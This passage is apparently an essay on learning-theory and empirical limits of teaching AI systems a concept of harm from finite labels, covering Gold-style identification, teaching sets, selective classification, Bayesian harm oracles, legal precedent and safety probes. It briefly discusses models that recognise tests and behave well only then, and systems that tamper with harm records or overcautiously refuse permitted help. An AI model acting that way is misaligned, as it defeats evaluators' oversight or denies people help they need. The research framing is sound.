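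The main objection is that functions can fit the evidence equally well without being equally plausible. Suppose that before any tests, a researcher gives the truthful function a probability of 99 percent. She spreads the remaining 1 percent over an endless list of dated functions, giving the first 0.5 percent, the second 0.25 percent, and so on. Having infinitely many rivals therefore doesn't by itself make the truthful function unlikely. To show that it is unlikely, Arvan would need something like the equal weighting that Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject.

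Arvan's own proposal has the same problem. He recommends dealing with AI the way societies deal with people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behavior and deter bad behavior. But the evidence that deterrence works is also finite, and it fits "deterrence works until 2030" just as well as "deterrence works".

But the researcher's calculation also supports part of Arvan's case. If the truthful function and all its rivals predict the same test results, passing the tests leaves her confidence at 99 percent, a figure that came from her initial judgment about which functions were plausible. That judgment is easy to defend for emeralds, because we know of no way for a stone's color to depend on when someone first examines it, but it is harder to defend for language models. Arvan claims that models can detect when someone is testing them and give the answers they predict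 the experimenters want. A model could learn to behave well whenever a prompt looks like a test, and unlike the midnight function, that rule depends on something the model can detect in the prompt.

More tests that a model can recognize as tests won't rule this out. Arvan is right that no finite set of tests can prove a model aligned, but he hasn't shown that tests combined with other evidence, such as evidence about how training shapes a model, could never make alignment probable.

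### Gold and endless examples

In 1967, E. Mark Gold studied a version of this problem in which the examples never stop. In his framework, a language is any set of strings, and the learner has a list of candidate languages, which may be endless. An adversary secretly picks one candidate as the target and presents its strings one by one. The adversary can present them in any order and repeat them, but must eventually present every string in the target. After each string, the learner guesses a candidate. The learner identifies the target in the limit if all its guesses are correct from some point on, though nobody tells it when it has reached that point.

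Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, illustrate the framework with whole numbers. Each candidate language contains the multiples of some number. If the target is the even numbers, every example also fits the language of all whole numbers, so no example ever rules out the larger language. A learner can still succeed here by always guessing the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen. (The paper says that this collection makes detection impossible, which by its own theorem would rule out identification too, but the divisor rule does identify the target.)

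For other collections, no learner can succeed. Suppose the candidates are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, together with the set of all positive whole numbers. The adversary repeats 1 until the learner guesses {1}, then adds 2 and waits for the guess {1, 2}, and so on. If the learner never makes one of these guesses, the adversary keeps repeating the numbers already shown, and the learner is wrong forever. If the learner makes all of them, the adversary eventually presents every positive whole number, and the learner has guessed wrongly infinitely many times.

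Gold also showed that negative examples can change this. Suppose the learner eventually sees every possible string, correctly labeled as in or out of the target. It can then guess the first candidate on its list that fits all the labels so far. Any wrong candidate ahead of the target misclassifies some string, so the learner will rule it out by the time it sees that string's label. Only finitely many candidates come before the target, so the learner eventually settles on it.

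### Safe identification

Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026) prove in *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* that labels for harmful strings are not always enough for a learner to identify the safe language, even though they resemble the negative examples that Gold's learner needs. In their setting, an adversary picks a target language and a harmful language, which may overlap. The safe language contains the target strings that aren't harmful. Every string in the target language eventually arrives tagged "target", and every string in the harmful language eventually arrives tagged "harmful". A string in both gets both tags, possibly at very different times. According to their Theorem 3.1, for every learner there are candidate languages, and a choice among them, on which the learner fails.

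The proof uses integers as strings. The adversary acts as if the target contains every integer, so it eventually presents each one with the tag "target". At first the adversary tags only 0, 2, 4 and so on as harmful. Whenever the learner guesses the right safe language for the current stage, the adversary tags one more negative number as harmful, which makes the guess wrong.

| Stage | Numbers in the harmful language | Safe language |
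|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 2, 4, … | −1, −2, −3, … and 1, 3, 5, … |
| 2 | −1 and 0, 2, 4, … | −2, −3, −4, … and 1, 3, 5, … |
| 3 | −1, −2 and 0, 2, 4, … | −3, −4, −5, … and 1, 3, 5, … |
| No last stage | every negative number and 0, 2, 4, … | 1, 3, 5, … |

If at some stage the learner never makes the right guess, the adversary stops there, and the learner never identifies the safe language. If the learner makes the right guess at every stage, the adversary goes on forever. Every negative number is then harmful, and the safe language is just the positive odd numbers. The learner has guessed a larger language infinitely many times, so it fails here too. The lists of candidates contain every language the adversary might need.

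In this construction, the learner never gets a label that means "safe". At stage 1, for example, the number −5 has only the tag "target", and the tag "harmful" may or may not follow. Anastasopoulos and colleagues instead attribute the failure to strings that may be in neither the safe language nor the harmful one, which would keep the learner from seeing every negative example. Strings that never receive a label would cause trouble, but this construction has none, because every integer eventually gets the tag "target".

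A developer who relies on user complaints learns that some outputs are harmful, but an output without a complaint may be harmless or may just not have received one yet. Explicit "harmless" labels would remove this ambiguity, provided that annotators had checked for every relevant harm.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove that generating safe strings is at least as hard as identifying a language, even though the learner doesn't have to identify the whole safe language. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed in 2024 that a learner with no harmful language to avoid can eventually produce new strings from the target for every countable collection of languages, even when it can't identify the target. Anastasopoulos and colleagues also require the learner to recognize when there are no safe strings or only finitely many, and no algorithm can decide in general whether any safe string exists,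 even with complete descriptions of the target and harmful languages.

Safe generation becomes possible again if every pair of candidate target and harmful languages leaves infinitely many safe strings. The learner can then be cautious by using the smallest target language and the largest harmful language that still fit the labels. Without this guarantee, that caution might leave it with nothing to produce. The researchers conclude that too broad a definition of harm can make the task impossible.

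### When every string gets a label

Karbasi and colleagues reach a more encouraging result about a different task, detecting whether a language model hallucinates, or produces false statements. For a detector given only true statements, this task is exactly as hard as identification in Gold's sense. But detection becomes possible for every countable collection of languages if the detector eventually receives every possible string, correctly labeled as true or false.

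A simple detector proves this. Until it receives a string that is labeled false and that the model can produce, it reports that the model doesn't hallucinate. After that, it reports that the model does. The detector is correct from the start if the model produces no falsehoods. Otherwise, the label for a falsehood it produces will eventually arrive, and the detector will be correct from then on.

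The same method would work for harm using only the labels for harmful strings, even in the setting of Theorem 3.1, where every harmful string eventually gets labeled. Harm labels alone can therefore show that a model produces something harmful, although they may not be enough to identify the safe language. But the detector can never confirm that a model has no harmful outputs. Even after a billion labels, its report would be the same for a model with none as for one whose harmful outputs haven't been labeled yet.

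Karbasi and colleagues see their result as theoretical support for training on human feedback, but the support is limited because a real labeled set is always incomplete.

### What the limit results leave open

These theorems concern the worst case. Theorem 3.1 only requires that some collection of candidates defeats each learner, and its proof uses languages chosen for the purpose. Anastasopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that other harmful languages, such as all strings containing the word "bomb", should be easy to avoid. The adversary also watches the learner's guesses and chooses the next example to make the learner fail, which ordinary users and annotators don't do. But random data wouldn't remove every obstacle, and Karbasi and colleagues say their detection results also hold for randomly generated data.

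Success in the limit is also a strange standard for a product. A guard model that misclassified only one rare string would never count as having identified harm, however useful it was, while a learner that was wrong for its first 10⁴⁰ labels and right from then on would count as a success, although no developer could wait that long. A developer can't use either the impossibility theorems or the positive ones to work out how often a guard model trained on 86,759 labels will misclassify new requests.

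## When a few examples are enough

The four labels on the barber, the umbrella, the rugby players and the falling brick fit 16 concepts of harm and don't determine the label of any other case. A designer who rules out some concepts before seeing any labels can learn much more from the same four labels.

### Narrowing the class

Suppose each of the three features (injury is likely, someone affected has not consented, and the person acts deliberately) can only count toward harm. Adding a feature may turn a harmless act into a harmful one, but never the reverse. Mathematicians call concepts with this property monotone, and only 20 of the 256 concepts on the eight cases have it.

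Annotators labeled the builder's falling brick (110) harmful and the barber's haircut (001) harmless. The mugger's attack (111) has the same features as the falling brick and is also deliberate, so it must be harmful too. The dancer's brush against her partner (000) must be harmless, because it differs from the haircut only in being accidental. Four concepts remain, and they differ only in how they classify the boxer's punch and the roommate's diary.

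| Surviving concept | Boxer (101) | Diary (011) |
|---|---|---|
| Injury likely and no consent | harmless | harmless |
| Injury likely, and either no consent or deliberate | harmful | harmless |
| No consent, and either injury likely or deliberate | harmless | harmful |
| At least two of the three features | harmful | harmful |

The region of agreement has grown from four cases to six. The labels haven't changed, so the whole gain comes from the assumption.

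A stronger assumption settles all eight cases. Suppose harm is a conjunction, meaning an act is harmful exactly when it has every feature on some list. Three features allow eight lists, including the empty one, which would make every act harmful. The brick fell by accident and was still labeled harmful, so "deliberate" can't be on the list. The rugby clash shows that likely injury isn't enough by itself, and the umbrella shows the same for lack of consent. Only "injury likely and no consent" remains, so the designer didn't need the barber's label.

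This result depends on assuming that a list can only require features to be present. If a list can also require a feature to be absent, then "injury likely, no consent and not deliberate" also fits the four labels, and the labels no longer determine whether the mugger's attack counts as harm.

### Teaching sets

A designer who already has a concept in mind can ask how few labels would convey it. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) made this question precise. A teaching set for a concept c, which the paper calls a teaching sequence, is a labeled set that fits c and no other concept in the hypothesis class. It has to work for every learner that chooses a concept consistent with the labels. Otherwise the teacher and the learner could agree on a code in which, for example, showing the fifth case means "concept number five".

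If the class consists of the 20 monotone concepts, "injury likely and no consent" has a teaching set of three labels: the brick is harmful, and the boxer's punch and the diary are harmless. The brick's label implies that the mugger's attack is harmful too. The punch's label implies that the rugby clash, the haircut and the dancer are harmless, since they have no features that the punch lacks, and the diary's label implies the same for the umbrella. "At least two of the three features" needs six labels, one for each case with exactly one or two features. Without the monotone assumption, every concept needs all eight labels.

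The annotators supplied only one of the three labels that would have taught the rule "injury likely and no consent". Their other labels were correct, but labeling the boxer or diary example would have been more useful.

The difference in how many labels concepts need grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty features give 1,048,576 possible cases. Under the monotone assumption, a concept that requires two particular features still needs a teaching set of only three labels, while "at least 10 of the 20 features" needs 352,716.

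Goldman and Kearns also found classes in which one concept is as hard to teach as possible. Suppose a tester thinks that a chatbot gives harmful answers to at most one prompt but doesn't know which, if any. If there is such a prompt, labeling it conveys the whole concept. But showing that there is no such prompt requires labeling every prompt, because each harmless label clears only one. Arvan's worry about safety testing has the same structure.

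Choosing a teaching set also requires a teacher who knows the concept. Developers usually collect labels for harm because nobody can state the concept, so they can't work out which labels would identify it. But if someone proposes a concept, developers can still check whether their labeled set would exclude its rivals.

### A driving test for values

A tester can use well-chosen cases to examine a system instead of teaching it. In *Value Alignment Verification* (2020), Brown, Schneider and colleagues looked for the equivalent of a driving test, a short list of questions that shows whether a robot's values match a human's.

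They describe values with a reward function, which gives each situation s a number R(s). They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features,

R(s) = w · φ(s),

where φ(s) lists the features of the situation and w lists the human's weights. The robot uses the same features but may have different weights, w′. It is exactly aligned if every course of action that is optimal under its own weights is also optimal under the human's.

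Suppose that in some situation action a is best for the human and action b is worse. Let Φₐ be the total of the features that follow from a if the human's best policy is followed afterwards, with later features counting for less, and define Φ_b in the same way. A robot with weights w′ ranks a above b if w′ · (Φₐ − Φ_b) > 0. Each such inequality rules out some weights, and Brown and colleagues prove that a robot whose weights satisfy all of them is aligned. Some of the inequalities follow from others, so the tester can shorten the test by dropping them.

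In one example, a robot has to reach a goal on a small island. The human's reward is 50 for the goal, −1 for each ordinary square and −50 for water. There are infinitely many possible weightings, but the tester needs to ask only two questions: whether the robot would rather reach the goal than visit more ordinary squares, and whether it would rather cross ordinary squares than water.

Besides the weighted sum, the proof assumes that the robot is rational, meaning it always does what is best under some set of weights, and that its answers reflect those weights. If the tester can only ask what the robot would do in a given situation, exact verification is impossible. A robot that sometimes acts at random might give the right answer once and do something else the next time.

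Brown and colleagues also built approximate tests for a simulated driving task, using preferences between pairs of routes. When the preferences came from a simulated human with a definite reward function, the best tests were 100 percent accurate, including one with only six questions. A pilot with real people's preferences produced a test with 72 percent accuracy. People may have answered inconsistently, or their values may not have fitted the formula. The pilot doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

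Another of their theorems doesn't require the weighted sum. Two queries are still enough to verify a robot, even across infinitely many environments with the same reward function. But the tester must be able to build any environment, and each query returns the robot's choices in every situation in an environment, so two queries could contain more verdicts than any labeled set.

### Answering only where the concepts agree

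When several concepts fit the labels, a system can keep all of them. It classifies a new case if every concept in the version space assigns it the same label, and otherwise it abstains, perhaps by passing the case to a person. With the monotone assumption and the four labels, it would classify the mugger and the dancer and abstain on the boxer and the diary.

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) analyzes this procedure as a form of selective classification, which is classification with the option of declining to answer. If the true concept c* is in the hypothesis class and every label is correct, the system never makes a mistake, whatever the distribution of new cases. Since c* fits the labels, it belongs to the version space, so any unanimous verdict is also the verdict of c*. El-Yaniv and Wiener also show that no other method can guarantee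 zero errors and answer more cases. For example, a method that gave a verdict on the boxer would be wrong if c* were one of the two surviving concepts that disagree with that verdict.

The system can check whether the concepts agree without listing them. It adds the new case to the labeled set as harmful and checks whether any concept in the class still fits, then repeats this with the label "harmless". If both labels are possible, it abstains. El-Yaniv and Wiener show how to do this efficiently for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. It is more common to abstain when one classifier's confidence is low, but they point out that this isn't the optimal rule. A guard model could be very confident about a case even when concepts in the version space disagree about it.

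A system that never makes a mistake has lower coverage, meaning that it answers a smaller share of new cases. If the class H is finite and the m labeled cases come from the same distribution as the new ones, then with high probability the system abstains on at most about |H|/m of new cases, up to a constant factor and a small allowance for an unlucky sample. Bounds for ordinary learning, which tolerates some errors, contain the logarithm of |H| instead. This makes little difference for 20 concepts, but for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ concepts the logarithm is about 693, while |H| has 302 digits. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that their bound is nearly the best possible for finite classes in general.

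When the class is infinite, an error-free system may have to abstain on every case. This happens for some distributions even with linear classifiers. But if the cases form a few bell-shaped clusters, linear classifiers have a useful coverage guarantee.

Wrong labels are also a serious problem. If annotators had mistakenly marked the barber's haircut as harmful, the only monotone concept that fit the four labels would be one that counts every deliberate act as harmful. The system would then never abstain, and it would classify the boxer's punch as harmful with the same unanimous support as the mugger's attack.

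In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) study a learner that receives the correct label whenever it abstains. Their guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the cases, so it doesn't depend on a distribution either. The learner abstains only when two surviving concepts disagree, and the label then eliminates at least one of them. It can therefore abstain at most |H| − 1 times.

"Knows What It Knows" gives the example of a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a particular peacemaker is there too. The owner wants to predict fights but doesn't know who the two are. Twenty patrons can form 1,048,576 different groups, but there are only 20 × 19 = 380 ways to choose an instigator and a peacemaker. The owner will have to say "I don't know" at most 379 times.

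Other classes are much harder to learn without mistakes. To learn a conjunction of n features without ever making a mistake, a learner may have to abstain on the order of 2^(n/2) times. A learner that guesses "false" whenever it is unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes. For 100 features, that is roughly 10¹⁵ abstentions against at most 101 mistakes. But if the concept is harm, guessing "false" means guessing "harmless", so each mistake would be a harmful case that the system let through.

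AI safety researchers call this problem inductive ambiguity identification. In the 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor describes a classifier that learns to recognize cats from pictures of house cats and dogs. The pictures may not determine whether a wild cat is a cat, so the classifier should ask. Taylor sees two main obstacles to using Li and colleagues' method for this. It works only for very simple classes of concepts, and it requires the true concept to be in the class, which is unrealistic for a system that learns about the real world.

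### Plausible theories of harm

In a version space, every surviving concept counts equally, so one far-fetched concept can make the system abstain. Probabilities can be used to discount it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) replaces concepts with theories. Each theory assigns probabilities to the data and to whether an action will cause harm. The system starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it as data arrive.

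Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which one. Averaging their forecasts could be dangerous if the member who is right is outnumbered. Using the most pessimistic forecast would be safe, but it would let the least sensible member decide everything. They therefore use the most pessimistic forecast among the plausible theories.

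Theories are ranked by their current probabilities, and a theory is plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest probability forecast by any plausible theory. This holds even if the distribution of the data changes over time. If the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a single cautious theory is eventually enough for this bound, but the result gives no figure for how much data that takes.

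For example, a designer might give the four concepts in the table above prior probabilities of 60, 20, 15 and 5 percent, in that order. The boxer's punch is harmful under two of them, whose probabilities add up to 25 percent. If the system forbids acts with more than a 30 percent chance of harm, averaging would allow the punch. But if the designer wants 95 percent confidence in the bound and can't rule out that the 5 percent concept is the true one, she must set α below 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, which makes all four concepts plausible. The most pessimistic forecast is then a 100 percent chance of harm, so the system forbids the punch. With this guarantee, the system again allows an act only if all four concepts classify it as harmless.

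Bengio and colleagues found a similar trade-off in an experiment with a ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a payout is too high. The player considered 1,024 theories about the payouts, all equally likely at the start. With α close to 0, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. For values in between, the safeguard performed much like one that averaged the theories, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse. The theorem would require α below about 0.00005 for 95 percent confidence, which is at the overcautious end of the range. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution among the unsolved problems.

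Another difficulty is distinguishing harm from the recording of harm. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when someone records it. As long as the recording works, the two make the same predictions, so no amount of data favors either one. If the recording ever fails, the data will favor the theory about records. Labels raise the same difficulty, because where annotators overlook a harm, "what annotators mark as harmful" fits the labels better than "harmful" does. Bengio and colleagues suggest making α small enough to keep both theories plausible. If the theory about real harm counts tampering with the records as harmful, the system could then try to avoid tampering.

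### Precedent

Judges in common-law countries have long used a finite list of decided cases to decide new ones, and they rely on something like the monotone assumption. The philosopher John Horty built formal models of this reasoning. In them, a case consists of factors, some of which favor the plaintiff and some the defendant. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) explains his "result model", in which an earlier decision binds a new case if every difference between the two makes the new case at least as strong for the side that won.

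The labels on the lock-and-alarm requests can serve as decisions of this kind, with "harmful" and "harmless" as the two sides. Two factors favor "harmful" in the request about the neighbor's lock: the aim is to open a lock, and the owner hasn't agreed. The woman who has lost her own key also wants to open a lock, but she is the owner. The case for "harmful" is weaker for her request, so the decision about the neighbor's lock doesn't bind it. The decision that fitting a new lock is harmless doesn't bind it either, because fitting a lock doesn't involve getting past one. Whoever decides her case can choose either label, and the decision will bind later cases that are at least as strong for the same side.

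Under the result model, past decisions bind exactly those of the eight acts on which the monotone concepts agree. The decision about the brick binds the mugger's attack, the decision about the haircut binds the dancer, and no decision binds the boxer or the diary. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) discusses the result model alongside Horty's "reason model", which also includes the factors that the judge considered sufficient for the decision.

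Earlier decisions can conflict. One court may decide for the plaintiff, and another may decide for the defendant in a case that is even stronger for the plaintiff. A later case may then be bound both ways. Such a pair of labels would leave a version-space learner with no concepts, and a large labeled set from many annotators probably contains such pairs. In *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, Canavotto generalizes the reason model to cover contradictory decisions and argues that the model handles them sensibly.

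Ilaria Canavotto and Horty have also brought precedent into machine ethics, the field that studies how machines could follow moral and other norms. In *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, Canavotto (2023) describes how a body of norms can grow one decision at a time, with different people deciding cases as the need arises. A robot childminder, for example, could follow the parents' earlier decisions where those are binding and ask the parents otherwise. If a parent questioned what it did, it could name the decision it had followed, which a neural network trained on the same decisions couldn't reliably do. However, someone would first have to describe every situation in terms of factors.

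### Cases without a verdict

A selective classifier abstains because the labels don't determine the right answer, but a judge without a binding precedent may face a case that has no right answer yet. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed such cases in *The Concept of Law* (1961) under the name "open texture". A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly applies to cars. But the rule's makers may never have thought about electric toy cars, or about whether the quiet of the park matters more than children's enjoyment. Hart argued that when such a case comes up, someone has to choose between these interests, and the choice makes the rule more definite.

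The same can happen with harm. A user might ask a chatbot to imitate her dead mother from old letters. If a developer asks annotators to label this request, they will, but some may never have considered the question before. Those annotators are deciding how "harmful" will apply to requests like this one, rather than reporting a view they already held.

In such cases c* has no value, so the guarantee that a system never makes a mistake loses its original meaning. It can still mean that the system never contradicts a decision people have already made. Li and colleagues' limit on abstentions also holds, because their argument needs only that each label eliminate a concept, whether the label reports a view or decides a question.

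The order of the decisions can matter, however. A panel might accept the monotone assumption but have no view yet on the diary or the umbrella. If it considers the diary first and calls it harmless, it must also call the umbrella harmless. If it considers the umbrella first and calls it harmful, it must also call the diary harmful. Two panels could therefore follow the same procedure correctly and end up with different concepts of harm.

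A developer whose system abstains should therefore find out why. If people already have a view that the labels haven't captured, more annotators will help. If people don't have a view, more annotators will produce a majority, but someone still has to decide whether that majority should set the rule.

### The assumption is also a claim about harm

The main objection to all of these methods is that they begin with an unproved claim about harm. The monotone assumption, that adding a harmful feature never makes something less harmful, can fail even though it seems almost undeniable. Suppose annotators mark a question about how much bleach would kill someone as harmful. Mentioning a child would normally make the question more worrying. Yet a parent whose child has just drunk bleach may ask much the same question, and a chatbot should help her immediately. The designer could add a feature for emergencies,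 but would still need to anticipate other exceptions.

Labels can refute the monotone assumption, but establishing it takes a great many of them. If annotators marked the brick as harmful and the mugger's attack as harmless, no monotone concept would fit. The four actual labels fit some monotone concepts, but they also fit 12 concepts that aren't monotone. Labeling the mugger "harmful" and the dancer "harmless" would exclude all 12. In general, the possible cases form pairs that differ only in whether the act is deliberate, and if neither case in a pair has a label, acting deliberately might still make a harmful act harmless. Annotators would therefore have to label at least half of all possible cases, which no one could do for requests to a chatbot.

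Abstention doesn't protect the system from a false assumption. If every monotone concept that fits the label on the bleach question also classifies the parent's question as harmful, the system will refuse her without requesting a label. It requests labels only where the surviving concepts disagree, so it won't discover mistakes they all share.

One reply is that every learner needs some bias, as the no-free-lunch theorems show, and that people can at least criticize a written assumption. This is a good reason to prefer explicit assumptions, but it doesn't show that any particular assumption is true.

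The designer also has to choose the features before making an assumption about them. Goodman's riddle shows how much this choice matters. Suppose the designer replaces "no consent" with "mixed", which is true when exactly one of "no consent" and "deliberate" is true, and keeps the monotone assumption. The same four labels then imply that the boxer's punch is harmful and the diary is harmless, but they don't settle whether the mugger's attack is harmful.

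Brown and colleagues call shared features their biggest assumption. They respond that features can be as complex as necessary, that a neural network can learn them, and that robots can sometimes detect when a feature is missing and ask for it. But the more complex the features are, the less is ruled out by requiring a concept to be a weighted sum of them. If one feature were "harmful", every concept of harm could be written as a weighted sum, and the whole problem would be computing that feature.

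Even ordinary features require judgment. Before anyone could label the eight acts, someone had to decide that a boxer consents to being punched and that a rugby player consents to an accidental clash of heads. The concept "injury likely and no consent" is only as definite as these decisions, and people disagree about consent as well as harm.

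## What trained models do with cases beyond the labels

Developers of guard models rarely write down an assumption such as monotonicity, and their models rarely abstain. The developers train a neural network on the labels, and the network classifies any text it receives. Training therefore selects one of the enormous number of concepts that fit the labels. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one of these concepts instead of another.

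### How training picks a concept

A support vector machine (SVM) is simple enough that we can work out its inductive bias by hand. It draws a flat boundary between the harmful and harmless cases and puts it as far as possible from the nearest case on either side. Suppose it receives the four labels on the barber, the umbrella, the rugby players and the falling brick, with each feature coded as 1 or 0. The widest gap is around the boundary

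(injury likely) + (no consent) = 1.5,

so the SVM learns "injury likely and no consent". It classifies the mugger's attack as harmful and the boxer's punch as harmless.

Now replace "no consent" with "mixed" (exactly one of "no consent" and "deliberate"), as in the discussion of Goodman's riddle. The acts, labels and learning method haven't changed, but the boundary is now

(injury likely) + (mixed) = 1.5.

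This SVM reverses both verdicts but fits all four labels just as well, so we can't tell from the labels which concept an SVM has learned.

A language model develops its own features during pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and a probe or guard model built on it inherits them. The network's architecture makes some concepts easier to represent than others. The optimization procedure adds another bias, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples affect which solution training reaches.

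Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, show how much the order of training examples can matter. They used about 7,400 pairs of responses to teach three language models that had lost their built-in safety training to refuse harmful requests. Each pair had one safe and one unsafe response to the same prompt. They trained one version of the model Qwen3-8B on the pairs in random order, and another on pairs drawn from a pool that began with the easiest and gradually added harder ones.

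The random-order version assigned the safe response a higher probability in 86.1 percent of held-out pairs, and the growing-pool version did so in 86.0 percent. But on AdvBench, a separate set of harmful requests, the random-order version gave harmful responses to 45.9 percent of requests, and the growing-pool version did so for 17.1 percent.

The random seed also made a difference. Kumar and his coauthors trained each version three times with different seeds. For the random-order version, the standard deviation across the three runs was 0.2 points on the held-out pairs and 10.3 points on AdvBench. A developer who looked only at the held-out pairs would have seen neither difference.

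### Probes that learned the phrasing

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) investigated what probes learn when trained to detect harmful requests. They trained each probe, an SVM, on a language model's last-layer activations at the last word of each request. The training data for each probe included up to 500 harmful requests from one dataset and up to 500 benign requests from another.

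The probes were more than 98 percent accurate on held-out requests from the two datasets used to train them. For the tests on other datasets, the researchers always used Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, as the benign training set, and either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful one. Across seven language models, the probes correctly classified 79 to 95 percent of the requests in Dolly, another benign dataset. They correctly classified 0 to 31 percent of the requests in HarmBench and 0.4 to 43 percent of those in AdvBench, two harmful datasets that were not in their training data.

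HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so a probe that scores 0 percent has classified all of them as benign, whereas random guessing would have classified about half correctly. The probes therefore mostly defaulted to "benign" on unfamiliar text rather than guessing at random, which also helps explain why they did so well on Dolly. We can't determine from these figures whether the probes still gave harmful requests somewhat higher scores than benign ones. If they did, a different threshold would have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

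Larger models didn't help. When the harmful training examples came from BeaverTailsEval, a probe on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 caught 29 percent of HarmBench, and one on the 70-billion-parameter version caught 13 percent. Moving the probe to the first or middle layer made little difference, and neither did using models without safety training.

To find out what the probes had learned instead of harm, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o make the harmful requests harmless while keeping their grammar and length the same. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8 to 37 percent of these cleaned requests as harmless. The researchers then had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned requests, and accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 percent.

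Together, these tests cover all four combinations of content and phrasing. The table gives the share of requests that the probes flagged as harmful, although the training sets and models weren't the same in every cell.

| | Phrasing similar to the harmful training set | Other phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | nearly all | 0–43% |
| Harmless content | 63–92% | 0–17% |

The verdicts follow the phrasing much more closely than the content. The apparent success in the bottom-right figure isn't good evidence that the probes detected harmless content, since they also let through most harmful requests with unfamiliar phrasing.

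The bottom-left figure may be somewhat exaggerated. Many cleaned requests were probably near copies of requests that the probe had learned to flag, and GPT-4o was told to choose replacement words that looked or sounded like the originals. "How to make a bread" is also not quite normal English. But the probes also flagged 40 to 80 percent of the safe prompts in XSTest, a separate test of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, so individual words such as "kill" evidently influenced them as well.

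Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short sequences of words. On held-out requests from the training datasets, these classifiers were 84 to 100 percent accurate, and above 95 percent for most pairs of datasets. A classifier can therefore score high on these datasets without any understanding of harm, though this doesn't prove that the probes also count words.

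### One harmful source and one benign source

For a probe trained on BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca, "harmful" and "comes from BeaverTailsEval" fit every label equally well, as "harmful" and "written by GPT-3.5" did in ConceptGuard. No label could have distinguished the intended concept from the other one. The problem is worse because the probe has more features than examples. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it reads an internal state of 4,096 numbers but learns from at most 1,000 labeled requests. A flat boundary can then separate the requests under almost any assignment of labels, so a very wide range of boundaries fits the actual labels.

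Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They varied the language model, the layer and the type of classifier, but they trained every probe on one harmful source and one benign source. A fairer test would use several sources on each side and include harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones, so that a probe couldn't separate the two classes by recognizing BeaverTailsEval's phrasing.

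*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) suggests that how a model handles cases beyond the labels depends a good deal on its training data. The paper introduces LEG, a small guard model that classifies a prompt and highlights the words that led to the verdict. The largest version wrongly flagged 22 percent of the safe XSTest prompts when trained on a dataset called AEGIS2.0, and 1.6 percent when trained on WildGuardMix. WildGuardMix includes harmless prompts about things like killing a Python process, which a model would misclassify if it flagged every prompt containing an alarming word.

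The comparison isn't conclusive. Training LEG adjusts a whole network, whereas training a probe only fits a boundary through fixed activations. XSTest also contains prompts similar to those in WildGuardMix, so the test was closer to the second version's training data than to the first's.

### Evidence of a broader concept

A language model may have a concept of harm even when a probe fails to detect it. When Wang and colleagues directly asked three of their models whether requests were safe, the models were 96.5 to 100 percent accurate on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. Some of these requests may have been in the models' training data, but the models could still produce verdicts their probes missed.

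In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for the concept of harmfulness inside three chat models. Chat models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so "harmful" and "the model will refuse this" fit almost the same labels. A pattern of activations that separates harmful from harmless requests may therefore represent either harmfulness or refusal.

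The exceptions can separate the two concepts. Chat models sometimes answer a harmful request, and they sometimes refuse a harmless one, such as a question about how to kill the lights in a room. Zhao and colleagues first averaged the activations for harmful requests that a model refused, which gave a center μ₁, and for harmless requests that it answered, which gave a center μ₀. They then scored the activations h of each exceptional request by

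s(h) = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₀),

where cos measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A positive score means that the request is closer to the refused harmful ones.

The scores depended on where in the text the researchers measured the activations. At the last word of the user's request, harmful requests that the model answered were mostly closer to the harmful center, and harmless requests that it refused were mostly closer to the harmless center. Chat software adds a few fixed markers after the request. At the last marker, the pattern reversed, and the activations grouped requests by whether the model was about to refuse.

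These groupings are only correlations, so Zhao and colleagues also changed the model's activations directly. They computed the difference between the harmful and harmless centers at the end of the request, which they call the harmfulness direction, and added it while the model processed harmless requests. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. With the harmfulness direction added, the model began to switch from "No" to "Certainly". Adding a refusal direction, computed the same way from the last marker, generally left the answer at "No".

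This is better evidence than a high score on held-out cases, because harm and refusal predict opposite answers. If the harmfulness direction represented only refusal, adding it should have produced more "No" answers. Subtracting the direction from harmful requests led the model to answer "No", which is also what one would expect if the direction represents harm.

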